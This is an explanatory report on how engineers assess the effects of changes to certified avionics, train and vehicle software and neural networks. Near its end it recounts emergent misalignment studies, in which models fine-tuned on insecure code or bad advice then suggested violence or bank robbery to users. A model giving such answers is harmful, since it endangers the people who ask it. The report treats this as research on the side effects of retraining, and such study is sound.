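Suppose the builder of the train door controller gives F1 a window of 5 milliseconds in each 50-millisecond cycle and the other four functions 10 milliseconds each. The changed speed filter, F2, needs 20 milliseconds instead of 10. Without partitions, it delayed everything that ran after it, and the event log, F5, lost events. With partitions, the operating system interrupts F2 after 10 milliseconds and F5 runs as usual. The door lock and the speed display may receive an outdated speed, but the trace links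 already lead from F2 to both of them. The engineers can therefore rerun the seven tests that the links select and keep the old results of the three log tests.

To repair F2, the engineers have to give it a longer window. The spare 5 milliseconds are not enough, so they must take time from another function and check that it still finishes. Every function also relies on the schedule, which is configuration data. The FAA's draft assigns such data the same software level as the component that uses it.

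### Acceptance in steps under DO-297

RTCA published DO-297, its guidance on integrated modular avionics (IMA), in 2005. The document divides initial approval into four tasks and adds a fifth for changes and a sixth for reuse.

| Task | What the company has to show |
|---|---|
| 1. Module | The shared computer and its operating system provide the documented resources and partitioning |
| 2. Application | One program works on that computer and stays within its limits |
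| 3. System | The whole set of programs fits, and the configuration is correct |
| 4. Aircraft | The installed system works with the rest of the aircraft |

The developer of the shared computer publishes a "usage domain", a complete list of the conditions its users must meet. If every program meets them and the partitioning works, the system can be "composable", meaning adding a program does not invalidate any verified requirement of the programs already there. The applicant can then verify each program separately instead of retesting all of them on the complete system.

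Under the FAA's *Integrated Modular Avionics Development, Verification, Integration, and Approval Using RTCA/DO-297* (2013), the agency accepts a stage of this work only after accepting the stages it depends on. A company may ask for an acceptance letter, which lets it reuse a component on another aircraft without the FAA examining all the evidence again. The FAA issues these letters only for modules and applications, and only as part of an actual aircraft or engine project.

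An acceptance letter covers one exact version of a component, so any change makes it invalid. To get another, the company has to show that the new version meets DO-297's guidance on changes. Reuse on different hardware is also limited, since a newer processor from the same family does not automatically count as "the same target hardware". Incremental acceptance therefore protects the evidence for neighbouring components better than the evidence for the component itself.

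The FAA issued its draft replacement for the 2013 circular on 4 May 2026, with comments due by 29 May, according to ARSA (2026), a trade association for aircraft repair companies. Under the draft, applicants would consider a change at three levels, which differ in how far its effects are likely to spread.

| What changes | Evidence that engineers may have to revisit |
|---|---|
| One program, within its limits | That program's evidence and that of programs using its output |
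| The allocation of time or memory | Evidence for every program whose share changes |
| The operating system or processor | Potentially the evidence for every program |

Different companies may supply the programs and the computer, so the draft also recommends that they agree on how to tell each other about changes. EASA's *AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* already includes an incremental certification approach linked to European equipment approvals.

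### Components that come with their own evidence

Many aircraft may use the same operating system or communications library. The FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (2004), known as AC 20-148, lets the developer of such a component package its certification evidence for reuse. For each objective of DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, the developer claims full, partial or no credit, lists any assumptions and states what remains for the integrator, the company that combines the component with other software.

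For example, the developer may assume that the integrator will use the same compiler with the same options. An integrator who uses different options loses the credit that depended on that assumption. Even if all the assumptions hold, the integrator usually has to analyse timing, memory and coupling, because these depend on the other software and the computer, and the developer can't test that combination before it exists.

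As with IMA components, a change to a reusable component invalidates its acceptance letter and requires a change impact analysis. AC 20-148 retains the warning thresholds for spare memory and time that the FAA deleted from its 2003 order. The FAA still lists the circular as active, so applicants who modify such a component can refer to official figures.

### Assumptions and guarantees

Partitioning stops a program from corrupting its neighbours' memory, but the program can still send them wrong data. In *Modular Certification*, Rushby (2001) proposes handling this with assume-guarantee reasoning. His example is a thrust reverser, which redirects the engine's thrust to slow the aircraft after landing. The reverser's controller may use sensor data from the engine controller.

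1. Engineers verify the reverser controller on the assumption that the engine controller behaves in a stated way, such as sending valid data.
2. They verify the engine controller on a similar assumption about the reverser controller.
3. They show that each controller guarantees what the other one assumes.

If programmers change the engine controller, engineers check whether it still gives the same guarantees under the same assumptions. If it does, this argument for the reverser controller remains valid.

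The reasoning is circular, and Rushby warns that it can be unsound. Suppose each controller guarantees only that its data will be valid if the other's data are valid. If both send invalid data from the start, neither has broken its guarantee. The argument works if the guarantees refer to time. Suppose both controllers start with valid data, and each guarantees valid data at the next step if everything it has received so far was valid. Both will then send valid data at the second step, then at the third, and so on. Rushby cites a rule for circular arguments by the computer scientist Kenneth McMillan, which Rushby had checked with a theorem-proving program.

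Rockwell Collins' *Compositional Reasoning for Architectural Models* (2016) illustrates such contracts with numbers. The whole system must keep its output below 50 whenever its input is below 10. It contains three components:

- A guarantees output < 2 × input, if its input is below 20.
- B guarantees output < input + 15, if its input is below 20.
- C adds its two inputs.

Suppose components A and B both receive the system's input, which stays below 10, and C adds their outputs. A's output stays below 20 and B's below 25, so the total stays below 45. If engineers replace B with a version that guarantees only output < input + 18, the total stays below 48 and the system's guarantee still holds. They have to verify the new B, but not A or C. If the new B guarantees only output < input + 25, the limit on the total rises to 55, and the contracts no longer establish that the system is safe.

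The connections between components matter as much as the components. If B received A's output instead of the system's input, the original B could produce almost 35 and the total could approach 55, even though every component would still satisfy its own contract.

Certification also has to cover what happens when something fails, so Rushby separates normal guarantees from weaker, abnormal ones. The reverser controller might normally use the engine controller's data, but check that the data are recent and do something safe if they stop arriving. Engineers then have to rule out a "domino effect", in which one component's failure weakens a second component's guarantee, which in turn makes the first component behave worse. To do this, Rushby proposes ranking faults and guarantees by severity and showing that a fault at one level never leads to a guarantee at a worse level. Such a contract for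 MCAS would have had to state what the function did when its angle-of-attack reading was wrong.

Rushby also advises against letting one component control another's progress. If the engine controller waited for the reverser controller to acknowledge each message, a failure of the reverser controller could stop the engine controller too. An edit that adds acknowledgements to make communication more reliable can therefore create a new way for failures to spread.

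Rushby does not think that engineers can certify every kind of part separately. A Concorde tyre's normal connections to the aircraft are mechanical and thermal, but a disintegrating tyre can pierce a fuel tank in the wing, which no description of its normal interface would include. Software behind partitions is a more promising case because the partitions block most of the unintended routes by which one part can affect another. Even so, Rushby wrote in the later slides, *Compositional Certification*, that he knew of no stringent certification regime that endorsed this kind of assurance. He called AC 20-148 and DO-297 "weak mechanisms".

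### Modular safety cases and their missing savings

The Industrial Avionics Working Group, a consortium that included BAE Systems and AgustaWestland, tried a modular approach to certification on a military aircraft. Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues (2007), in *The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification*, report that recertifying a change often cost nearly as much as the original certification, or more. The cost of recertification depended on the size of the system, and the consortium wanted it to depend on the size of the change.

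The UK Ministry of Defence funded the consortium to write a modular safety case for the aircraft's mission computer software. A safety case is an argument that a system is safe, together with its supporting evidence. The project kept its conventional safety case, so the trial added little risk.

The engineers first listed likely changes, such as new functions and obsolete hardware, and used the list to decide where to divide the argument into modules. They then recorded what each software element guaranteed and what it depended on. Separate contracts connected the modules. If module A referred directly to a claim in module B, rewriting B could force an edit to A. With a contract between them, the engineers could update the contract and leave A unchanged.

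The trial showed that a modular safety case was feasible for this type of computer, but it did not measure savings. Fenn and colleagues describe lower recertification costs as an assertion, and their process for incremental certification was still immature. The modular version also costs more at the start, and they doubted that it would be worthwhile for small systems. Its main technical weakness is that dependencies can be missed. Engineers in the trial identified them by hand, and a later impact analysis would also miss any they overlooked. Fenn and colleagues thought that higher-risk systems would need a more formal method.

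### Programs that run at the same time

Fixed time windows work well when programs take turns on one processing unit, or core. A multicore processor can run different programs on several cores at once. These programs can slow each other down even if each stays within its window, because the cores often share a cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data.

Suppose a flight control program on one core reads memory 100,000 times per cycle. A read takes 10 nanoseconds if the data are in the shared cache and 100 nanoseconds otherwise. If all the data are in the cache, the reads take 1 millisecond. Programmers then change a map display on another core so that it uses more memory, and its data push a fifth of the flight control data out of the cache. The reads now take 0.8 + 2 = 2.8 milliseconds, even though the two programs exchange no data and neither has written to the other's memory.

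This is a serious objection to keeping old timing evidence. EASA's AMC 20-193 (2022) and the FAA's AC 20-193 (2024) address it by requiring applicants to identify such "interference channels" and verify that their countermeasures work. Engineers might reserve part of the cache for each core, limit how often a core can access main memory, or switch off the other cores. If the applicant demonstrates robust partitioning across the cores, it can verify each program and measure its worst-case running time separately. Without robust partitioning or adequate countermeasures, it has to test the programs together in their final configuration. A change to the map display then puts the flight control program's timing tests back in the impact set.

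### A simple controller behind a complex one

Contracts are hard to write for a neural network, because engineers may be unable to verify any useful guarantee about its output. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, does not rely on such a guarantee. It has a complex controller that performs well, a simple one that engineers can verify, and a decision module that switches between them.

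The decision module needs to know when the simple controller can still rescue the system. Engineers calculate a recovery region, a set of states from which the simple controller keeps the system within its safety limits. For some systems they can describe it with a function V, which acts like a measure of distance from a safe resting state:

recovery region = all states x with V(x) ≤ c

Engineers choose c so that the whole region lies within the safety limits. They then prove that V never increases under the simple controller, so a system that starts in the region stays there under that controller. Before carrying out a command from the complex controller, the decision module checks whether the next state would still be in the region. If not, it switches to the simple controller. The proof does not depend on the complex controller, so engineers can replace that controller without repeating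 the proof.

ASTM F3269, an industry standard from 2017, applies a similar idea to unmanned aircraft, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft systems in general. Trusted software checks the inputs, monitors safety and switches to a recovery function when necessary. Engineers call this run-time assurance because part of the protection operates while the system is in use. *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy*, a presentation on aerospace software, traces the approach to Simplex and proposes using assume-guarantee contracts as the monitor's checks.

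### The taxiing aircraft

*Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer et al., 2020) applied the 2017 standard to a neural network that guides an aircraft while it taxis. The network uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, and a conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. Cofer and colleagues surrounded the network with several different monitors and generated critical parts of the trusted software from formal specifications. In their demonstration, the system remained safe even when the network had defects. This is encouraging for updates because retraining can introduce defects.

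As a simplified example, suppose an aircraft taxis at 10 metres per second, and its brakes take one second to respond and then slow it by 2 metres per second every second. It travels 10 metres before braking starts and 25 metres while braking. If it is heading 10 degrees away from the centreline, it moves about 6 metres sideways over those 35 metres. If the monitor's estimate of the aircraft's position could be wrong by a metre, the monitor must command braking at least 7 metres from the edge.

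The calculation uses the aircraft's speed, brakes, heading and position, but none of the network's weights. Engineers can therefore retrain the network without redoing the calculation or the monitor's tests, as long as partitioning still protects the monitor. Changing only the weights usually has little effect on how long the network takes to run, but a larger network could take longer or slow the monitor through a shared cache.

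### Whether the network may then change freely

For the taxiing aircraft, the monitor could get the aircraft's position from satellite navigation and inertial sensors, which do not depend on the camera. It could then detect the aircraft leaving the runway, but not a vehicle parked on the runway. If the network also had to recognise vehicles, the monitor would need another trusted way to detect them.

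The network that checks the train's doorway is harder to protect. A light beam across the doorway can detect a passenger standing in it, but may miss a coat strap caught between the doors. The builder presumably added the network because simple sensors missed such things. For anything that only the network can detect, an error in the new weights remains dangerous, and engineers still have to work out which of the ten thousand test images to rerun.

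Some monitors also use machine learning, for example to recognise images unlike those in the training set. After the engineers retrain the door network for snow, such a monitor might keep rejecting snowy images until they retrain it as well. In that case, the monitor would belong in the impact set too.

The fallback must also be safe. Keeping a train's doors open is safe while it stands at a platform. Stopping is usually safe for a taxiing aircraft, but less so on a runway where another aircraft is about to land. An aircraft in flight needs a fallback that can keep flying it.

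Even with trusted inputs and a safe fallback, the risk depends on how often the network gets into trouble. Suppose the safety assessment allows the aircraft to leave the runway at most once in 10 million taxi runs. The old network heads for the edge once in 1,000 runs, and the monitor fails to stop it in one of every 10,000 such cases:

- Old network: 1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 10 million
- Updated network: 1/50 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 500,000

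The update raises the risk to twenty times the limit, even though the monitor works as well as before. At an airport with 500 taxi runs a day, the update would also increase emergency stops from about one every two days to ten a day. Each stop could delay other aircraft or endanger them.

The network could change freely only if the monitor met the limit even when the network headed for the edge on every run. The monitor could then fail at most once in 10 million cases, which is a thousand times stricter than the figure above. If the monitor can't achieve that, the engineers have to show that each updated network triggers it less often than an agreed rate. About 3,000 representative runs without a trigger would give 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. The engineers would have to repeat these runs after every retraining but would not need to trace any weights.

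## How accurately engineers predict the effects of a change

The rules for aircraft, cars and trains all rely on engineers to work out what a change affects. Studies of ordinary software show that engineers often miss some of the effects, so it would be unfair to expect perfect impact analysis for neural networks.

### Precision and recall

Arnold and Bohner proposed judging an impact analysis by dividing the size of the estimated impact set by the size of the actual one. Ideally the result is 1, but two sets of the same size can also have nothing in common. Researchers therefore usually report two other figures:

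- precision = correctly selected items ÷ all selected items
- recall = correctly selected items ÷ all items that belong in the set

When the slower speed filter on the train door controller made the event log lose events, the engineers needed to rerun all ten tests but found only seven through the trace links. All seven were needed, so precision was 100 percent, but recall was 70 percent because they missed three. If an engineer corrects the colour of the speed display and reruns all ten tests when only the three display tests matter, precision is 30 percent and recall is 100 percent.

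The first mistake is worse, even though its figures look better on average. If engineers leave out the three log tests, the old results stay on file as valid evidence, and nobody has a reason to check them until the log fails in service. Rerunning seven unnecessary tests takes some extra time, but an engineer who examines a wrongly flagged item can usually see that the change does not affect it.

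### Predicting which classes would change

*Impact analysis* is easiest to score when it predicts which parts of a program developers will edit, because the edits can be counted later. Lindvall and Sandahl (1998) scored such predictions in *How Well Do Experienced Software Developers Predict Software Change*, which covers four years and two releases of a system at the Swedish telecom company Ericsson. As part of their normal work, developers listed the C++ classes they expected to change for each new requirement. A class is a unit of code that groups data with the functions that use them. The project used the lists to estimate costs and choose which requirements to implement.

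Jönsson and Lindvall give these figures from the Ericsson research, for a system of 136 classes:

| | Changed | Did not change |
|---|---|---|
| Developers predicted a change | 30 | 0 |
| Developers did not predict a change | 64 | 42 |

The developers predicted that 30 classes would change, and all 30 did (100 percent precision), but 94 classes changed in total, so recall was only 32 percent. They were right about 72 of the 136 classes (53 percent). Predicting that every class would change would have been right for 94 (69 percent) and would have missed none of the classes that changed.

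For some individual requirements, the developers changed exactly as many classes as they had predicted, and for others up to seven times as many. The perfect precision also somewhat overstates their accuracy, because they fairly often predicted a class for one requirement and then changed it for another.

The developers did not realise how much they were missing. In a companion paper, *Traceability aspects of impact analysis in object-oriented systems* (1998), Lindvall and Sandahl report that the developers felt sure about the number of classes but less sure about the hours of work. To find out what a requirement would affect, the developers mostly asked knowledgeable colleagues. They seldom consulted the design models, partly because these lacked detail. In *Impact analysis in software evolution* (2003), Lindvall suggests that a class's size and its relations to other classes could help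 developers find candidates for change they would otherwise overlook.

These results come from one telecom project in the 1990s, and its developers were estimating costs, not deciding which safety tests to repeat. Safety engineers can also redo the analysis after the programmers finish, when comparing the code with the baseline shows every edited class. That comparison would have revealed the 64 missed classes, but not effects on code that nobody edited, such as the delayed event log.

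### What people who analyse safety evidence report

In *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice* (2016), de la Vara, Borg and colleagues asked practitioners how they determine what a change does to safety evidence. They advertised the survey in LinkedIn groups, on mailing lists and among their contacts in late 2013 and early 2014. They received 97 valid responses from 28 countries and 16 industries, of which aerospace was the most common. Ninety of the respondents answered the questions about problems.

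| Problem | In most or all projects | Never |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient tool support | 50% | 11% |
| Difficulty estimating the effort a change requires | 47% | 4% |
| Vast number of items to trace | 41% | 8% |
| Trace links too coarse to show the consequences | 38% | 10% |
| Too few trace links to show the consequences | 37% | 6% |
| Difficulty determining the effect on safety | 33% | 4% |
| Assessors not confident that the change was managed properly | 20% | 20% |

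More experienced respondents reported these problems only slightly less often. This fits the Ericsson results, where experience did not prevent developers from underestimating changes.

Respondents did much of the work manually. When source code changed, 32 percent worked out the effects without any automation. For changes to assumptions and operating conditions, 68 percent did so, the highest share for any kind of evidence. That is worrying because these assumptions are easy to overlook, as they were when Boeing expanded MCAS. De la Vara and colleagues attribute the 1996 Ariane 5 rocket accident to poor management of changed assumptions.

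De la Vara and colleagues suspect that some companies fail to keep their safety cases up to date too. A safety case refers to many other documents, so changes to those documents should often affect it. Yet 29 percent of respondents said that changes had affected safety cases in few projects or none. The researchers acknowledge other explanations, such as that engineers may write the safety case only after most of the changes.

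The survey answers make it hard to believe that the complete trace tables the standards call for were normal practice. But they don't measure how many affected items engineers miss. The respondents were volunteers describing their own experience, and one who reported too few links in "most projects" might have meant that a handful were missing, or thousands. The answers are also more than a decade old, and tools have improved since.

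### A tool that learns from old impact reports

Engineers who lack trace links can sometimes recover them from past work. One company that makes safety-critical industrial control systems had collected thousands of impact reports. Its software has more than a million lines of code, and its developers must analyse every code change before committing it, according to *Software Engineers' Information Seeking Behavior in Change Impact Analysis* (2017). *Advancing Trace Recovery Evaluation* (2016) explains that each report should name the requirements involved and the tests to run. The reports therefore contain trace links, but these are hard to find because they are in text attached to individual issue reports.

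Borg, Wnuk and colleagues built a tool called ImpRec that reuses past impact analyses (*Supporting Change Impact Analysis Using a Recommendation System*, 2016). When a developer receives a report that, for example, a display freezes after a restart, ImpRec searches for similar old issues, looks up which documents earlier developers listed as affected, and presents a ranked list of those documents. The list covers requirements, test descriptions and other documents, but not source code.

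The researchers first tested ImpRec on the company's past data. They gave it 4,249 impact reports from before July 2010, then the titles of later issues, and compared its suggestions with 320 links in the later impact reports. A fifth of these links led to documents that no earlier report had mentioned, so its recall could not exceed 80 percent. Its ten highest-ranked suggestions had a recall of about 40 percent and a precision of about 5 percent. With 50 suggestions, recall reached only 54 percent.

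How much such low precision matters depends on how serious it is to miss a document. Borg and colleagues calculated scores that combined precision and recall, giving recall different weights. A list of two suggestions scored best when precision and recall counted equally, and a list of twenty scored best when recall counted ten times as much.

Eleven developers in Sweden and India received the ImpRec tool in 2014, and ten of them used it, in 43 sessions altogether. It provided something relevant in 30 of those sessions. It suggested 78 affected documents, 49 listed in the finished impact reports and 29 identified only by the participants.

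The 37 percent figure can't be taken as the share of required content that the reports omitted, because twelve sessions concerned issues that had no finished report when the study ended, and eight of the 29 documents came from one product manager, who usually read impact reports instead of writing them. Some participants may also have counted too much as affected. The reports probably still had gaps, even though the company reviewed them carefully because its safety case relied on them.

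The developers disagreed about how much their manual reports missed. One estimated that the reports covered 75 percent of what they should, while another thought his own were so good that improving them would make little practical difference. "What we miss as developers are items we don't have a relation to," said a team leader, who thought developers knew which code to change but were worse at tracing the change to requirements and system tests.

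Another developer said that if a report listed too much, the external safety assessor might demand extra implementation and testing that could delay development by two years. The safety team therefore polished the answers before sending them. Engineers under this pressure may leave out doubtful items, even though those are the ones they should check in safety work.

A longer list of suggestions might not help, because the participants overlooked 19 of the 49 suggestions that matched the finished reports, and one said he probably never looked beyond the tenth. Users may therefore achieve lower recall with a tool than it achieves in a simulation. One developer also warned that the tool could carry errors from old reports into new ones.

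### Language models and incomplete answer keys

ImpRec could suggest only documents that earlier reports had named. A language model could read the requirements and test descriptions themselves, so the 80 percent limit would not apply to it. It could also match "doors stay shut" to "prevent opening", which describe the same behaviour but share no words.

Measuring ImpRec's recall requires knowing what each change really affected. Borg and colleagues treated old impact reports as the correct answers, but their field study suggests that the reports were incomplete. Some of the results counted as false alarms in the simulation may therefore have been correct, so ImpRec's true precision may have been higher than 5 percent. Its true recall could have been higher or lower than 40 percent, depending on what share of the unrecorded links it would have found.

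*Change Impact Recommendation for JavaScript* (2026) scores its tool against a reference set that experts compile for each change. The tool receives the functions that a programmer modified and ranks other functions to inspect. The experts follow written guidelines on dependencies, but the paper does not treat their set as exhaustive. A tool that finds an effect the experts overlooked therefore gets a lower precision score.

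A better test for safety work would use changes that later caused failures. Researchers could give a tool only what engineers had before the failure and see whether it lists the item they missed. In the Hong Kong case, a tool that read only the development documents would probably have missed the problem, because the documents did not mention that the backup controller would stop receiving conflict zone data. A tool that also read the code might have found it.

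Until a tool has passed such tests, using it to add items to the impact set is safer than using it to remove them. If engineers checked only the documents flagged by a tool with 40 percent recall, they would miss 60 percent of the affected ones. If the tool only adds suggestions to a list that engineers have already made, its errors mostly waste their time. De la Vara and colleagues note that in many industries someone must formally review a tool's output anyway, unless the tool has been qualified, meaning formally shown to be reliable enough for its purpose.

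### Checks that do not depend on the links

Trace links are incomplete in practice, so some checks have to work without them. Tests of the whole system can, such as the log tests on the complete door controller or the safety tests that NASA wants repeated after any change to safety-critical code. But these tests cover only situations someone has thought of, and any test with too short a descent would have missed Volvo's brake fault.

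EN 50716 requires independent assessment from SIL 1 upwards. An independent assessor does not have the project's deadline and has less reason to keep the impact set small. But the project's report may show the assessor only what the project chose to include, so assessors also need access to the code, the test records and the comparison with the baseline.

Impact analysis for a neural network therefore does not have to find every effect of a change to match the analysis done for conventional software. But once the Ericsson developers had finished, they could read each edited class and work out what it did, whereas engineers who retrain a network cannot tell from reading the changed weights which inputs it will now handle differently.

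## What a small weight change does to a neural network

Change impact analysis relies on three features of ordinary software:

1. Each part of a program serves particular requirements.
2. The dependencies between parts separate the behaviour that a change can affect from the behaviour that it cannot.
3. Each part has its own tests.

The argument against using the method on neural networks is that weights have none of these features. We can check this claim with just a very small network.

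### Changing one weight out of six

Suppose a vehicle has two sensors with readings x1 and x2, and a network uses them to decide whether to brake. It has two units between its inputs and its output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y = h1 − 0.5 × h2

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The vehicle brakes if y is above 0. Retraining then changes the 0.5 to 0.6 and nothing else.

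| x1 | x2 | Old y | New y | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Brakes before and after |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.4 | Brakes before and after |
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.28 | Brakes neither before nor after |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.075 | −0.12 | Brakes before but not after |

The output y changes for every input with x1 above x2, because h2 is then positive, but the decision changes only in a thin strip of inputs. When x1 is 2, the vehicle no longer brakes if x2 is between 0 and 0.125, and when x1 is 1, it no longer brakes if x2 is between 0.333 and 0.375. If both readings range from 0 to 2, y changes for half of all possible inputs and the decision changes for 2.3 percent. Ten random tests would all miss the strip 79 percent of the time.

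### Where the trace links lead

An engineer can say that the changed weight makes braking less likely when x1 is larger than x2, but this describes only the arithmetic, and nobody wrote a requirement for it. The engineer could link the weight to the requirement to brake for obstacles, but the other five weights would have the same link. These links would help no more in choosing tests than tracing the door network's whole weights file as one item. No requirement mentions the strip either, because its edges depend on all the weights together. EN 50716 states that learned behaviour is not traceable.

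The dependencies are easy to trace, but they include every decision, because the changed weight affects y and y determines every decision. In a larger network, each unit usually passes its value to every unit in the next layer, so a change near the input can affect every output. An impact set that contained every input would have a recall of 100 percent and a precision of 2.3 percent. The engineer could narrow it by excluding inputs for which h2 is zero, since the weight has no effect on them. But retraining normally changes all the weights, including those that determine when h2 is zero.

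Every test of the network uses the changed weight, so Rothermel and Harrold's algorithm would select all of them. Some large language models are a partial exception because they contain many groups of weights, called "experts", and run only a few of them for each piece of text. If engineers changed one expert, tests that never used it would give the same results as before. Engineers would still have to watch for experts with unusual influence. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of experts are pivotal in such models.

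After an update, the network that checks the train's doorway has to process every stored image again, but at 20 milliseconds each, ten thousand images take less than four minutes. Trials with real passengers at stations are much more expensive to repeat. Rerunning the test images also can't show whether the update changed the network's decisions on other images.

### Weights with unusual influence

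Engineers might hope that a small change to a weight has a small effect. When one weight changes, the sum that it contributes to changes by

change in weight × value arriving at that weight

so the effect depends on the arriving value too. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports that one channel in OPT-125M, a small language model, carried values of about 6, while its neighbours mostly carried values between −0.2 and 0.2. Changing a weight by 0.1 would shift the sum by about 0.6 in that channel, but usually by no more than 0.02 in a neighbouring one.

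The same researchers flipped random bits in the model's stored weights, much as radiation might. They measured the damage by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Perplexity stayed close to normal in most of the 100 trials, but it exceeded 100 in five of them and reached 6,442 in the worst. An engineer who ran only ten trials could easily have concluded that such faults were harmless.

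Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found a more extreme case in Llama-7B, a model with about seven billion weights. Setting one particular weight to zero reduced the model's average accuracy on seven tests from 70.1 to 35.1 percent. When they instead kept that weight and set 7,000 other very large weights to zero, accuracy fell only to 69.2 percent. Given the text "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81 percent. Without that weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9 percent.

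Yu and colleagues call this a super weight. It sits in an early layer and produces an exceptionally large value that persists through the later layers. It could not be traced to any single requirement, because almost everything the model does depends on it.

*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) confirmed the collapse in five models, using the positions that Yu and colleagues had listed. In five other models, removing weights chosen by size had no measurable effect. Those models may still have super weights, since Yu and colleagues found theirs by looking for extreme values inside the network, not for large weights.

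The choice of test also affected how serious the damage looked. In OLMo-7B, removing the super weights increased perplexity more than 4,000-fold, but accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 percent. A team that relied on the science test could have seen only a moderate decline, even though the model could barely predict text.

Removing a weight is not a small change, though. Yu and colleagues also multiplied super weights by factors of up to 3 and found that some increases slightly improved accuracy. In the two fine-tuned models they mention, the super weights were in the same positions as in the original models, so engineers could list them once and check them after each update.

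Even a weight's known position is not a reliable trace link. *Superweight Surgery*, an online post by an individual researcher, describes removing the super weight from OLMo-1B and training a small patch that recovered about 93 percent of the lost performance. The patch produced a similar result through different weights rather than restoring the old one. Retraining could therefore preserve a behaviour but invalidate every recorded link between it and specific weights.

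### Better models that make new mistakes

Engineers cannot trace the effects of retraining through the weights, but they can compare the old and new networks on the same test cases. A negative flip is an input that the old network got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong et al., 2020) measured how often negative flips occur in image classification.

Two networks of the same type, trained on the same images with only the random starting numbers changed, were both right 78.3 percent of the time, but their answers differed on 10.4 percent of the test images. If half of these differences were new mistakes, called negative flips, replacing one network with the other would cause them on 5.2 percent of the images. Even replacing AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, with the far more accurate ResNet-152 caused negative flips on 3 percent.

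Engineers can therefore tell little about what an update broke from an improvement in average accuracy. Suppose the old door network is right on 9,800 of the 10,000 images and the new one on 9,850. The new network might have corrected 50 mistakes and made no new ones, or it might have corrected all 200 old mistakes and made 150 new ones. The engineers have to compare the results image by image to find out.

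Language models have the same problem. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) studied six updates to openly available models, and every update raised average accuracy. The old versions solved between 43 and 125 of 164 programming problems, and the new versions failed on 10 to 17 of the problems their predecessors solved. The models date from 2023 to 2025 and are small by current standards.

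Sheng and Lu also tried to predict which correct answers would become wrong after an update. Predictions that use only the old model would be the most useful for an impact analysis, because engineers could make them before the update. Sheng and Lu scored each method by how often it ranked a randomly chosen negative flip as riskier than a randomly chosen answer that stayed correct, so guessing would score 0.5. In the five updates they focused on, ranking answers by the old model's lack of confidence scored 0.74 to 0.84 on one set of multiple-choice questions, but only 0.44 to 0.64 on the programming problems.

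Their other methods require running the new model. This makes them unnecessary for a stored test with a known answer, because the engineers can check the new answer directly. The methods could help with new inputs, where nobody knows the right answer, but they are less accurate there. On the same multiple-choice questions, predictions based on the new model's confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 when the researchers considered only questions the old model had answered correctly, and 0.59 to 0.63 when they considered all of them.

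An update can also weaken a network without changing its test results on unaltered images. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that a new model may lose the old one's resistance to small, deliberate alterations of an image. Engineers have to repeat the tests with altered images to detect this loss.

### Narrow training with broad effects

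A negative flip usually occurs on the task the engineers retrained the model for. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples, can also affect unrelated tasks. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money.

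OpenAI researchers reproduced the effect and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). A model fine-tuned on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked how to make money quickly. Models fine-tuned on correct advice in the same fields did not become misaligned. Further fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples fully reversed the effect of the insecure code.

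The size of the effect varies greatly between models. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out questions from the subject of the training data. Their score is

(new rate of bad behaviour − old rate) ÷ (1 − old rate)

so a rise from 20 to 60 percent would score 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. The average score ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The first figure may be too high, because the model also lost some of its general ability. The second may reflect the fine-tuning method, which left much of that model's unusual architecture untouched. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs.

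Their comparison of tests is more relevant to recertification. Researchers usually measure emergent misalignment with eight standard questions. Averaged over the eight models, the misalignment rate on those questions was zero after fine-tuning on insecure code, even though the score for discrimination had risen by 0.18. In 68 percent of cases where two fine-tuned models had identical rates on the standard questions, their scores for at least one of the eight behaviours differed by more than 0.2. A short regression test can therefore miss a broad change or give the same result for quite different changes.

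Researchers disagree about the cause. Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to a "toxic persona" inside the model that fine-tuning strengthens. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that bad behaviour spreads less from tasks the model has learned poorly, perhaps because the model uses the same internal computations for well-learned tasks in different fields. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues could partly predict which questions would be affected. The model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning explained 20 to 50 percent of the variation in how harmless its answers were afterwards. Such predictions would help an engineer decide what to test first, but they are not accurate enough to justify skipping tests.

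Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, are more sceptical. They reproduced the effect but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the data. In their first experiments, 40 examples of good financial advice seemed to correct a misaligned model so thoroughly that further bad advice no longer affected it. But the good answers were longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, the model became misaligned again. This makes the "persona" explanation less certain, and it also makes impact analysis look harder, because an engineer would have to consider the length of the training answers as well as their content.

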